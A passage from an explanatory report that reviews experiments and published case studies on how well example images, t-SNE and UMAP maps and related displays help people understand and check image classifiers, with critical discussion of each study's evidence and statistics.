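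Glasgow and colleagues also compared the two groups on each photograph. Neighbours improved people's predictions most when they mostly belonged to the class that the classifier chose, and made predictions worse when few of them did. People therefore seem to have predicted whichever class most of the neighbours belonged to, such as "baseball" when most of the four pictures showed baseball. The study doesn't report what someone who strictly followed the majority would have scored, so we can't tell whether people also used their own judgement.

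The size of the benefit also depends on which photographs the researchers chose. They deliberately included many whose neighbours belonged to a different class. In a random sample, most photographs would probably be labelled correctly and have neighbours of their own class, so seeing the neighbours would change few predictions.

People shown neighbours were more accurate but slightly less confident (4.75 against 4.89 on a scale from 1 to 7). The test of the difference in confidence treated 5,960 predictions as independent, although each person made 40 of them, so it overstates how certain the difference is.

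Participants also wrote about 8,000 comments explaining their predictions. Those shown neighbours wrote more about the classifier, while the others wrote more about equipment, uniforms and the overall look of the picture. One successful participant concluded that the field and the uniforms mattered more to the classifier than bats and gloves. This may be true, but the study reports no test of it, such as editing the uniforms out of some photographs. The researchers analysed only some of the comments, mainly from people who had done particularly well or badly.

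### Changes in people's own labels

Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at labelling the photographs themselves. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% before they saw any neighbours to 93.4% in the last block, while the group without neighbours stayed at about 98% on the same photographs. For one photograph, 56% of the people with neighbours gave the right answer, compared with 99% of those without.

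Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the images as the classifier does, and describe this as people "mechanomorphizing" themselves. A simpler possibility is that some people, who could already see the neighbours on the screen when they gave their own label, answered for the whole group of pictures. Deliberately choosing photographs with neighbours from another class probably also made the drop larger than it would be in ordinary use.

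Either explanation matters if the viewer is meant to catch the classifier's mistakes. A doctor who adopts the classifier's view of a scan can no longer check it independently. Asking viewers for their own label before showing them any neighbours would be a sensible precaution, though the experiment didn't test it.

### Neighbours from t-SNE and neighbours in general

No group in this experiment saw four random photographs or neighbours chosen directly from the feature vectors. The result therefore shows that people predicted better with these four pictures than with none, but not whether t-SNE contributed to the improvement.

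Similar images might help no matter how the designer finds them. In the leaf experiment by Yang and colleagues, people benefited from similar photographs that the software found without t-SNE. Neighbours chosen from the feature vectors might work better than those from a map, since two-dimensional maps can lose most of an image's true neighbours. But they might also work no better, because the classifier's random forest compares individual numbers in the feature vector with thresholds, so the image with the closest vector doesn't necessarily get the same label.

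Researchers could separate these explanations by adding one group that sees random pictures and another that sees neighbours from the feature vectors. If neighbours from the feature vectors worked as well as those from the map, the map would be unnecessary for this purpose.

### Estimating accuracy from 400 images

In *Does the Layout Really Matter?* (Grossmann, Bernard and colleagues, 2021), participants saw a whole map and estimated the classifier's accuracy from it. The map contained 400 image thumbnails, each with a border whose colour showed which of four labels the classifier had predicted. Participants could zoom and pan, and they gave their estimate on a slider from 0% to 100%. They could not see the true labels, so they had to check whether each border matched its picture.

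The researchers made nine UMAP layouts by combining three sets of image features with three amounts of label information. They used the full features and two reduced versions, which kept 75% or 50% of the variation and grouped the classes less well. For each set, they gave UMAP none, some or all of the predicted labels. The layouts ranged from nearly random arrangements to tight clusters that each had one border colour. In the tight clusters, a wrongly labelled shoe should stand out among the shirts.

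Each person worked with only one layout and judged six classifiers, three for pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and three for photographs of animals. These were nearest-neighbour classifiers trained on 20 labelled images, which the researchers chose to bring accuracy close to 50%, 75% or 100%. The analysis covers 72 crowdworkers and 432 estimates.

| Target accuracy | Average error, clothing | Average error, animals |
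|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 points too high | 7.6 points too high |
| 75% | 9.8 points too low | 6.0 points too low |
| 100% | 10.9 points too low | 16.0 points too low |

People could tell the three levels apart, but their estimates were too close together. The estimated gap between the worst and best classifiers was about 15 points too small for clothing and 24 points too small for animals. The slider explains some of this, since nobody can overestimate an accuracy of 100%. Even so, a viewer who rates an excellent classifier 11 to 16 points too low could not reliably choose between two good ones. Overestimates and underestimates also cancel out in the averages, so individual errors were probably larger than those in the table.

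Grossmann and colleagues point out that people's estimates were more accurate than cross-validation, an automatic method that holds back some of the labelled images for testing. But cross-validation is easy to beat with only 20 labelled images. Even a fair test on 20 random images would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points for a classifier that is right 75% of the time. Without a map, a person could reduce that to about 4 points by checking the labels of 100 random images and counting the mistakes.

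Using predicted labels to arrange the map had almost no effect on errors, on the time people took or on how much they zoomed and moved around, and people found the grouped layouts no more helpful than the others. Stronger image features might have helped slightly. People underestimated accuracy by an average of 1.6 points with the full features, 7.7 with the middle version and 6.3 with the weakest, but differences this large could be due to chance (p = 0.087).

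The study had only eight people per layout, so it can't rule out a moderate effect. With 24 people for each version of the features, for example, a comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. All the layouts also came from UMAP, so the result may not hold for t-SNE.

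Still, layout could plausibly matter little for this task. People spent an average of 32 seconds on each set of 400 images, too little to check every one. Grossmann and colleagues think people zoomed in on part of the map and estimated the share of mistakes there, which works about as well in one arrangement as in another. People who took longer made smaller errors, though this may be because more careful people took longer. If so many people did rely on such estimates, the thumbnails and their predicted labels provided the information, and the display worked like a large exemplar display. Earlier studies found that grouping similar images helps people assign labels, so the result shouldn't be extended to other tasks.

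### A tree of images and a t-SNE grid

In *DendroMap* (2022), Bertucci, Hamid and colleagues compared a map with another way of arranging images by similarity. Their tool, also called DendroMap, starts with each image in its own cluster and builds a tree by repeatedly merging the two most similar clusters until only one remains. The screen shows some of the tree's branches as rectangles full of thumbnails, and clicking a rectangle divides it into smaller groups.

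The alternative was a t-SNE grid. Thumbnails on an ordinary t-SNE map overlap, so the software moved them onto a regular grid, moving them as little as possible overall. Users could zoom in once to see the images around a chosen point. Both displays used the same feature vectors from ResNet-50, which the researchers had trained further on the CIFAR datasets.

Twenty students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning used both displays, half of them starting with the tree and half with the grid. They had seven tasks:

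| Task | Measure | Tree | t-SNE grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 40 classes into four groups | Classes covered | 82% | 73% |
| | Overlap between groups (0 is best) | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Sort the images of one class into groups | Images covered | 66% | 67% |
| Find groups with few errors | Classifier's accuracy on them | 93.2% | 92.2% |
| Estimate proportions, such as red and yellow cars | Median divergence from the true proportions (0 is best) | 0.10 | 0.17 |
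| Find an image from a description | People who succeeded | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Find an image from a picture of it | People who succeeded | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Find an image with a wrong label | Reasonable answers | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The students performed about equally well with the two displays. With the tree, their groups covered more of the 40 classes but also overlapped more, and neither difference was significant at the 5% level. The tree looks better for estimating proportions and finding wrong labels, but Bertucci and colleagues report no significance test for either, and a difference of three people in 20 could easily be chance. The time taken didn't differ significantly for any task.

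The students' opinions differed more. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the tree 6.65 and the grid 5.80 when asked if they would like to use it again, and 6.05 and 5.15 for helpfulness in detailed analysis. Both differences were significant at the 5% level. The tree received higher ratings on eight of the ten questions, and the grid only on ease of learning. These ratings show that the students preferred the tree, but their answers to the tasks don't establish that it is the better tool.

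Besides arranging the images differently, the tree allowed more levels of zoom and displayed the number of images and the classifier's accuracy for each group, which participants found useful for some tasks. Participants might have rated a t-SNE map similarly if it had shown the same numbers beside each cluster. Bertucci and colleagues note that any display with several levels might have done as well as the tree.

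The grid was also a poor substitute for an ordinary t-SNE map. The researchers counted how many of each image's nearest neighbours by feature vector stayed close in each display. Ordinary t-SNE kept the most in all 12 sets of images. The tree came second and the grid last. Moving the thumbnails to a grid makes them easier to see but separates more neighbours, so the experiment can't show how the tree compares with an ordinary t-SNE map.

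### Clusters, distances and densities

In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how accurately people read the shapes on a map, which none of the experiments above did. They had 60 participants, nearly all graduate students. They used 12 methods to map eight collections, including photographs of five people's faces and a set of handwritten digits, and drew each image or other item as a grey dot. Participants drew loops around the points they chose.

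In four tasks, participants outlined every separate cluster, outlined the cluster that contained a given point, picked the cluster nearest to a given one, and picked the densest cluster. The researchers compared the answers with the class labels and with the distances and densities in the original data. In the table, precision is the share of points inside a participant's outline that belonged to the correct cluster.

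| Task | Highest precision | Average precision of the 12 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Outline all clusters | UMAP 89%, t-SNE 85% | 69% |
| Outline a given point's cluster | UMAP 86%, t-SNE 85% | 67% |
| Pick the nearest cluster | UMAP 44%, NMF 44% | 32% |
| Pick the densest cluster | t-SNLE 41% | 29% |

NMF (nonnegative matrix factorization) is a linear method, and t-SNLE is a linear version of t-SNE. UMAP and t-SNE were clearly the best methods for outlining clusters. Precision for picking the nearest cluster was low with every method. People averaged 32% across the 12 methods. Because the collections had three to eight clusters, someone who neatly outlined one of the other clusters at random would average about 28%. For density, a random choice would give about 21%.

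This agrees with measurements showing that such maps distort distances and densities, and it also shows that viewers don't correct for the distortion. Choosing another method helps only a little. Xia and colleagues had expected principal component analysis to be best for comparing distances because it is linear, but UMAP was significantly more precise. Loops on UMAP plots contained only 54% of the points in the nearest cluster, though, compared with 75% for NMF. One of the linear methods was significantly more precise than t-SNE.

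Viewers' high scores for outlining clusters would probably be lower with an unfamiliar collection. The researchers chose only collections whose classes at least one method could separate visibly. They also had 20 other people choose the best settings for each method, and these people knew the number and sizes of the true classes, which someone exploring a new classifier wouldn't know. Since every collection had real clusters, the experiment couldn't measure how often people see clusters in data that have none.

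### A preference for clear separation

Xia and colleagues also asked participants to rank the 12 maps of each collection by how well they separated the clusters. The best map received 12 points and the worst 1. UMAP averaged 9.3 and t-SNE 8.6, ahead of all other methods. The ranking largely matched how well people had outlined clusters (its correlation with precision was 0.73). But NMF, one of the two best methods for finding the nearest cluster, came last with 4.5. Someone who picks a map because its clusters look clear may therefore pick one that is poor for comparing distances.

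People had similar preferences when they could see the images. In *DumbleDR*, Morariu, Bibal and colleagues (2021) used 11 image collections and showed thumbnails instead of dots. In each round, 54 participants saw eight maps of one collection and divided 15 points among the maps by preference. They usually preferred UMAP to t-SNE, and both to principal component analysis. They disliked random-looking scatters, including UMAP maps made with only two neighbours per image.

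The researchers then tried to predict these choices from measurements of the maps. In one model, every map gets a score s, which is a weighted sum of its measurements, and the probability that people prefer map A to map B is

P(A over B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

This model correctly predicted 62% of choices for collections it hadn't been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. A more flexible model reached 70%. The most useful measurements in all the models included how sparse, skewed or thin the pattern of points was and how well the classes separated. These measurements describe only the plot, so a map can score well on them while misrepresenting the data. This doesn't show that people ignored accuracy, because they may have liked some maps whose neighbours did resemble one another, and the measurements may be correlated.

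In *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*, Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that practitioners choosing a map for analysis tend to favour one that looks interesting over one that is faithful to the data. This bias was stronger when colours showed the class labels and when people had less time to look. In published work on classifiers, maps usually have a colour for each class, and readers may only glance at them.

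People may also take clear clusters as proof that the method works. *Visual Cluster Separation Using High-Dimensional Sharpened Dimensionality Reduction* (2021) describes earlier experiments in which users preferred methods that separate clusters clearly and regarded separation as a sign of quality. This is reasonable if the clusters exist in the data. But people who adjust the settings until a map looks right, as Chari and Pachter describe, can end up choosing settings that exaggerate the separation, and readers cannot tell this from the finished figure. Stating in advance how to choose the settings, or choosing them by a measure computed from the feature vectors, would reduce the problem.

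### Novices and experts

Experience seems to make people more consistent. In a 2012 study by Lewis, van der Maaten and de Sa (described by Xia and colleagues and by Morariu and colleagues), experts and novices picked two good maps and a bad one from nine maps of grey dots. Both groups knew little about the data. The experts agreed with one another reasonably well, while the novices were very inconsistent.

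But consistent judgments can still be wrong, because experts who have all learned to like clear clusters will agree on a map that exaggerates them. Doh and colleagues measured bias in practitioners, so familiarity with these maps doesn't reliably stop people from choosing a map by its appearance.

Showing thumbnails of the images may also help people agree. In the experiment by Morariu and colleagues, an average of 18.5% of judgements went against the majority; an even split would have been 50%. Disagreement was lowest for photographs of single objects from different angles (11%) and highest for buildings in Oxford (24%), the collection that most participants rated as hard. But most participants were familiar with machine learning and embedding plots, so the study can't separate the effect of the thumbnails from that of experience.

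It is less clear whether experts judge a classifier better than novices do when both look at the same map. Grossmann and colleagues suggest that experts might make better use of grouped layouts than crowdworkers do, but only about 13 of their 72 participants claimed above-average knowledge of data visualisation, far too few to compare across nine layouts.

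## What the displays have revealed in use, and how researchers read them

In the experiments, researchers set the question and usually knew the answer, but people who use these displays in their work often don't know what they are looking for. The main difference among their published discoveries is whether anyone tested them by a method other than the display.

### A source tag on pictures of horses

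Probably the best-known discovery comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises measurements from many small patches of a picture. Both recognised horses very accurately.

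To find out how, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a classifier to divide the score for a label among the picture's pixels. These shares form a heatmap when drawn over the picture. On some horse pictures, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's highlighted a tag in the lower left corner naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

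Lapuschkin and colleagues then confirmed the discovery without relying on the heatmaps, by editing the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's label from "car" to "horse".

This first discovery involved neither example displays nor t-SNE. A grid of 16 random horse pictures would have contained at least one tag 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶), and about three on average. Yet people had used the collection for years without noticing the tags. Seeing a feature in a picture is not enough to discover that the classifier uses it if nothing else suggests it.

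Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the researchers developed a method called SpRAy to group them. It makes a heatmap for every picture of a class and then applies spectral clustering. This links similar heatmaps and uses the strengths of the links to compute numbers called eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues close to zero suggests how many groups there are. Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with links of strength 1 within a pair and 0.1 between pairs. In the simplest version of spectral clustering, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The first two are much closer to zero than the others, which suggests two groups.

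For the horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps. One highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted wooden hurdles and other parts of the riding environment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. t-SNE displayed the groups after clustering had found them. Each point on that plot represented a heatmap, so its success gives little evidence about ordinary embedding plots, whose points represent feature vectors.

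SpRAy also revealed a problem that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The neural network accepted only square pictures, so the software filled in the borders of other shapes. On aeroplane pictures, this filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. A large jump in the eigenvalues for aeroplanes suggested distinct groups, and a t-SNE plot made them easier to see. When the researchers changed how the software filled the borders, the network's output changed strongly, which confirmed the finding.

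### Skin colour in pictures of basketball

Stock and Cisse used an example display to find the racial bias they were looking for. They selected prototypes and criticisms for the ImageNet class "basketball" by how easily tiny changes to a picture altered its label, then compared the people in these pictures with those in the training images.

| Pictures labelled "basketball" | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
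|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

The training images were balanced, so the difference between prototypes and criticisms suggested that the classifier associated basketball with Black people. Stock and Cisse tested this on pairs of photographs from the internet whose main visible difference was skin colour. ResNet-101 labelled every picture of a Black person "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels.

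This test provides real evidence because it used new pictures and didn't depend on how the researchers had selected the prototypes. It is weaker than the test of the horse tag, because photographs of different people also differ in clothing, pose and background. A further analysis ranked the regions of one picture by their importance to the classifier, but the top region included the writing on the jersey as well as the player's skin. Changing only the skin tone in a photograph would separate its effect from the effects of these other features.

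It is unclear why the classifier learned the association. Stock and Cisse suggest that Black people may appear more often in basketball pictures than in pictures of other classes, which could be true even if the basketball class is balanced. They also found that the classifier often labelled pictures of Asian people in red clothes "ping-pong ball", and blue skies with street lamps "traffic light". What people find in a display depends partly on what they think to look for. Stock and Cisse concentrated on race because people spot such biases easily, and they expect the classifier to have many others.

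It is less certain that the examples had to be chosen so carefully. Stock and Cisse used this selection method because it had done best in their test with crowdworkers, who saw six pictures from each of six classes and then assigned a new picture to one of the classes.

| How the six pictures were chosen | Correct, prototypes only | Correct, half criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| By resistance to tiny changes | 55.0% | 57.1% |
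| MMD-critic | 53.2% | 50.6% |
| By confidence (above 0.9, or below 0.1 for criticisms) | 52.4% | 49.4% |
| At random | 49.8% | |

The 1,600 valid answers work out to about 230 per condition, so each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points. Even the largest difference in the table, between 57.1% and 49.4%, is only 1.7 times its standard error. Adding criticisms lowered the score for two of the three methods, although Stock and Cisse write that it always helped. The result also matters for displays sorted by confidence, because pictures with very high and very low confidence did no better than random ones. However, the task measured how well people learned the classes, and random pictures might have been worse at revealing the classifier's bias.

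### Unfamiliar tissue on a t-SNE map

In *Visualizing histopathologic deep learning classification and anomaly detection*, Faust, Xie and colleagues (2018) used a t-SNE map to make diagnoses. They retrained part of VGG19, a convolutional network, to recognise 13 classes of tissue and other material on microscope slides from brain surgery, including five types of tumour. They then mapped feature vectors from the last hidden layer for 350 to 600 training images per class.

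For each new slide, the software took up to 100 small images of suspicious tissue, added them to the training images and ran t-SNE again. It assigned an image to a class only if at least 85% of its 25 nearest neighbours on the plot belonged to that class. Otherwise, it counted the image as unfamiliar. A statistical test on these counts then gave the slide a single diagnosis, a short list of possible diagnoses, or the result "undefined".

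*Visualizing histopathologic deep learning classification and anomaly detection* reports that images of some unfamiliar tumours landed in the empty space between clusters. Its examples are a gliosarcoma, a rare variant of a tumour type in the training set, and a hemangioblastoma, a type absent from that set.

Faust and colleagues tested the procedure on 180 slides from 61 cases. At least three pathologists had agreed on each diagnosis, so the correct answers didn't depend on the map. Of the 147 slides with enough suspicious tissue, the network's ordinary class scores diagnosed 84% correctly and 16% incorrectly. The map diagnosed 68% correctly and 4% incorrectly, and gave no single diagnosis for the rest. The table shows some results by type.

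| Slides | Wrong diagnoses from class scores | Wrong diagnoses from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gliomas | 8 of 43 | 4 of 25 |
| Meningiomas | 1 of 55 | 1 of 47 |
| Metastases | 3 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| Conditions absent from training | 7 of 7 | No single diagnosis given |

The fall in errors from 16% to 4% makes the map look better than it is, because only the map could leave a slide undiagnosed. A procedure based on class scores would also make fewer mistakes if slides with scores below a cutoff went to a pathologist. Faust and colleagues examined such cutoffs, but objected that the best one has to be found after the results are known. The map gave no single diagnosis for 18 of the 43 gliomas. For the other 25, 16% of its diagnoses were wrong, only slightly lower than the 19% from the scores.

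The result for unfamiliar conditions is more impressive, because the diagnosis based on the scores was wrong for all seven slides. But the slides came from only three cases, so this promising demonstration is far too small to establish how often the map would reveal an unfamiliar disease.

This result probably differs from the evidence that t-SNE hides outliers because the software added many images from the same slide at once. t-SNE pulls a single unusual image towards images of other kinds, but when a hundred images are similar, most of each one's neighbour probability can fall on the others, and the group can form an island. If so, the method would work less well for an unfamiliar condition that appeared in only one or two images.

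The wide gaps that t-SNE draws between clusters mislead people about how different the classes are, but they were useful here. When Faust and colleagues used principal component analysis instead, the classes lay too close together for the procedure to work well. The researchers had also removed training images that fell among points of other classes on the plot, which made the clusters cleaner than the network's features alone would have.

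Faust and colleagues also drew conclusions from the overall arrangement of the map. Normal nervous tissue formed one large group, and the tumours closest to it were gliomas, which grow from brain cells. They saw this as a sign that the network organises tissue much as biology does. The same arrangement appeared when they repeated the sampling and training, so it wasn't an accident of one run. But their interpretation depends on distances between clusters, which t-SNE preserves poorly. Comparing average distances among the feature vectors would test it better. The pathologists' diagnoses support the procedure for flagging slides, but not this interpretation.

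### Kinds of error on a map of telescope images

More recent work shows a similar mixture of uses. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier for a telescope survey. Software subtracts an older picture of the sky from a new one, and the classifier decides whether what remains is a real change, such as a supernova, or a "bogus" detection caused by noise or poor alignment.

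Their UMAP plot shows feature vectors from the last hidden layer. Colours and shapes mark four outcomes: real changes that the classifier found, real changes that it missed, bogus detections that it rejected, and bogus detections that it accepted. Example images beside the plot come from five regions, including one with faint signals and another with pairs of bright and dark spots left by misalignment.

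Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues noticed that most errors lay where the plot's real and bogus regions met. They also concluded that the network distinguishes several kinds of bogus detection, although its training labels didn't. Both findings are plausible, but the plot alone is limited evidence for them. If the errors really lie near the classifier's boundary, their scores should be close to 0.5, which anyone with the scores can check. To test the second finding, someone could label a few hundred bogus images by cause and check whether their nearest neighbours among the feature vectors have the same cause. The example images can't show whether this finding is right, because the researchers assembled them by hand and matched them only roughly to places on the plot.

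The colours also depend on labels that may be wrong. To avoid labelling images by hand, the researchers trained the classifier on artificial supernovae added to real pictures, and counted every other detection in the survey as bogus. Some of those detections were real, so a genuine discovery can be counted as a false alarm, and someone who opens the images may find that the classifier was right.

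The researchers tried 20 combinations of UMAP settings and chose one by how widely it spread the points, but they warn that this spread doesn't measure accuracy. They call the plot a qualitative complement to their measurements, which include a separate test on 4,820 detections labelled with the help of manual inspection. In that test, the classifiers trained with the standard survey labels were right about 91% to 92% of the time.

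### Groups of failures in VibE

*VibE* (Yuan, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for groups of similar images on which a model fails. The tool represents images with CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text, and clusters the ones that caused errors. GPT-4, a language model, summarises each cluster and suggests possible causes of the errors. The user can then search for a suspected cause in words, such as "bread in the background", and compare the model's performance on images with and without it.

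The tool uses CLIP to cluster the images, so it works without access to the studied model's internals. But the clusters show which images CLIP represents as similar, and the studied model may group them differently.

The design followed interviews with seven machine learning engineers at a technology company, who had 4 to 11 years of experience. One described a food detector that performed badly on some pictures of burgers. All of these pictures also showed other dishes, and the engineer couldn't tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the problem. Yuan and colleagues found that engineers seldom tested such suspicions. They usually went straight to changing the model, collecting more data or adjusting how they measured performance.

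Suppose a comparison in the tool showed that the detector fails on 24 of 60 burger pictures with fries (40%) and 21 of 140 without (15%). The difference is about 3.6 times its standard error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the pictures with fries may also be darker or more crowded. To test whether the fries cause the failures, researchers could remove them from some of the pictures and run the detector again.

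Yuan and colleagues evaluated VibE through three case studies with expert interviews, on models that generate three-dimensional objects, reconstruct faces and detect objects. They report that the summaries were useful and that the visual displays helped users deal with ambiguous output from the language model. Case studies like these can show that experts find the tool helpful and how they would use it, but not that VibE finds more of the true causes than a plain list of errors would. Also, none of the three models was an ordinary image classifier.

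### How published work uses the plots

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed how researchers use these methods. They searched major visualisation journals and conferences for papers published since 2008 that had "visual analytics" or "visual analysis" in the title or abstract and mentioned such methods in the text. They found 312 papers and kept the 136 that used such a method to analyse data, excluding, for example, those that only introduced a new mapping method. Two people recorded which method each paper used, why its authors had chosen that method, and what task the plot was for.

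The papers used the plots for seven tasks. Three were finding outliers, clusters and similar points. The other four were comparing distances between points, distances between clusters, densities of clusters, and how clearly classes separate. Earlier studies, including the experiment by Xia and colleagues and one of Jeon's own, had found t-SNE and UMAP good for identifying clusters but poor for comparisons like these four. Class separation matters most for this report because Jeon and colleagues note that researchers commonly judge it to explain how a model distinguishes classes.

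The review confirmed that t-SNE and UMAP dominate this field, and that researchers use them for unsuitable tasks and without adequate justification. Jeon and colleagues classified papers by the task a plot was meant for, and someone who uses a plot for an unsuitable task may still reach a correct conclusion, or check it against the original data. The review covers papers on visual analytics, so its results may not apply to the much larger number of papers that include one t-SNE plot of a classifier's features.

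*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business used principal component analysis much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. They used plots both to explore data and to confirm what they already believed, in ways that could lead to bias or spurious interpretations.

Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who often use these methods to learn why misuse persists. The main reason was limited knowledge of how the methods work. Several participants saw t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism", which suggests that reviewers often don't know enough to object either. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight specialists about why years of published warnings had failed. They conclude that users have little motivation to read these papers, partly because they are difficult.

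They reluctantly propose that software choose the method and settings for the user's task. This could prevent someone from comparing cluster densities on a t-SNE plot, but they warn that it might also take control away from users and discourage them from learning. It wouldn't fix errors in reasoning about classifiers, because even a perfectly faithful map of feature vectors doesn't show which visible feature caused a prediction.

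Researchers interpret similar plots differently in two papers on medical and biological images. *Learning deep features for dead and living breast cancer cell classification* uses t-SNE to map feature vectors of 2,048 numbers, coloured once by true label and once by predicted label. It uses the maps to complement its measurements and examines the cell images in each cluster. This is a modest use of the maps, and readers can find the errors by comparing the two colourings.

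*Development of an artificial intelligence-based method for the diagnosis of the severity* draws a much stronger conclusion. It describes a classifier that grades heart valve disease in dogs from chest X-rays. In the classifier's t-SNE and UMAP plots, moderate cases lie between mild and severe ones. The paper takes this as confirmation that the features reflect disease severity and are not dominated by bias from how the X-rays were taken.

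The plots are compatible with that conclusion, but they can't confirm it. If sicker dogs more often had their X-rays taken in a particular clinic or position, a classifier that used those differences could produce the same order. The Fisher vector classifier could likewise separate many horse pictures by their tags. Agreement between the plots adds little evidence, since both methods start from nearest neighbours among the same feature vectors. Colouring the points by clinic or machine would be a first check, and testing the classifier on X-rays from a new clinic would be a better one.

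### Missed failures and unpublished patterns

Reports of discoveries tend to leave out failures that the display didn't reveal and patterns that turned out to mean nothing. An invented example shows how much these omissions can matter. Suppose 100 teams each inspect a plot of their own classifier, and ten of the classifiers rely on something they shouldn't, like the horse tag. Five of those ten teams spot the problem in their plot, and the other five miss it. Plots of 18 of the 90 sound classifiers also show a striking pattern, but the teams investigate and find no problem.

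If only the five teams with confirmed discoveries publish, readers see five successes and no failures, even though the plots missed half the problems and only 5 of the 23 striking patterns (22%) were real. The five reports could each be completely accurate and together still give a false impression of how reliable the plots are.

Requiring a test before publication would keep most of the 18 accidental patterns from appearing as discoveries, but it wouldn't reveal how many there had been. It wouldn't help with the five missed problems either, because nobody would know about them. The border filling on aeroplane pictures is a rare documented case of a missed problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only because they applied a second method to a classifier they had already inspected by eye.

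If a team compares error rates for 40 possible causes that have no real effect, about two will appear significant at the usual 5% level. A report that mentions only those two would seem convincing. Readers can judge a discovery better if the report states how many clusters or possible causes the team examined and whether the team tested the pattern on new images.

Researchers could measure how often displays work by training a large set of classifiers, giving some of them a known fault, and asking people who don't know which ones are faulty to inspect the displays for each one. They could then count how many faults people miss and how often people report faults in classifiers that have none.
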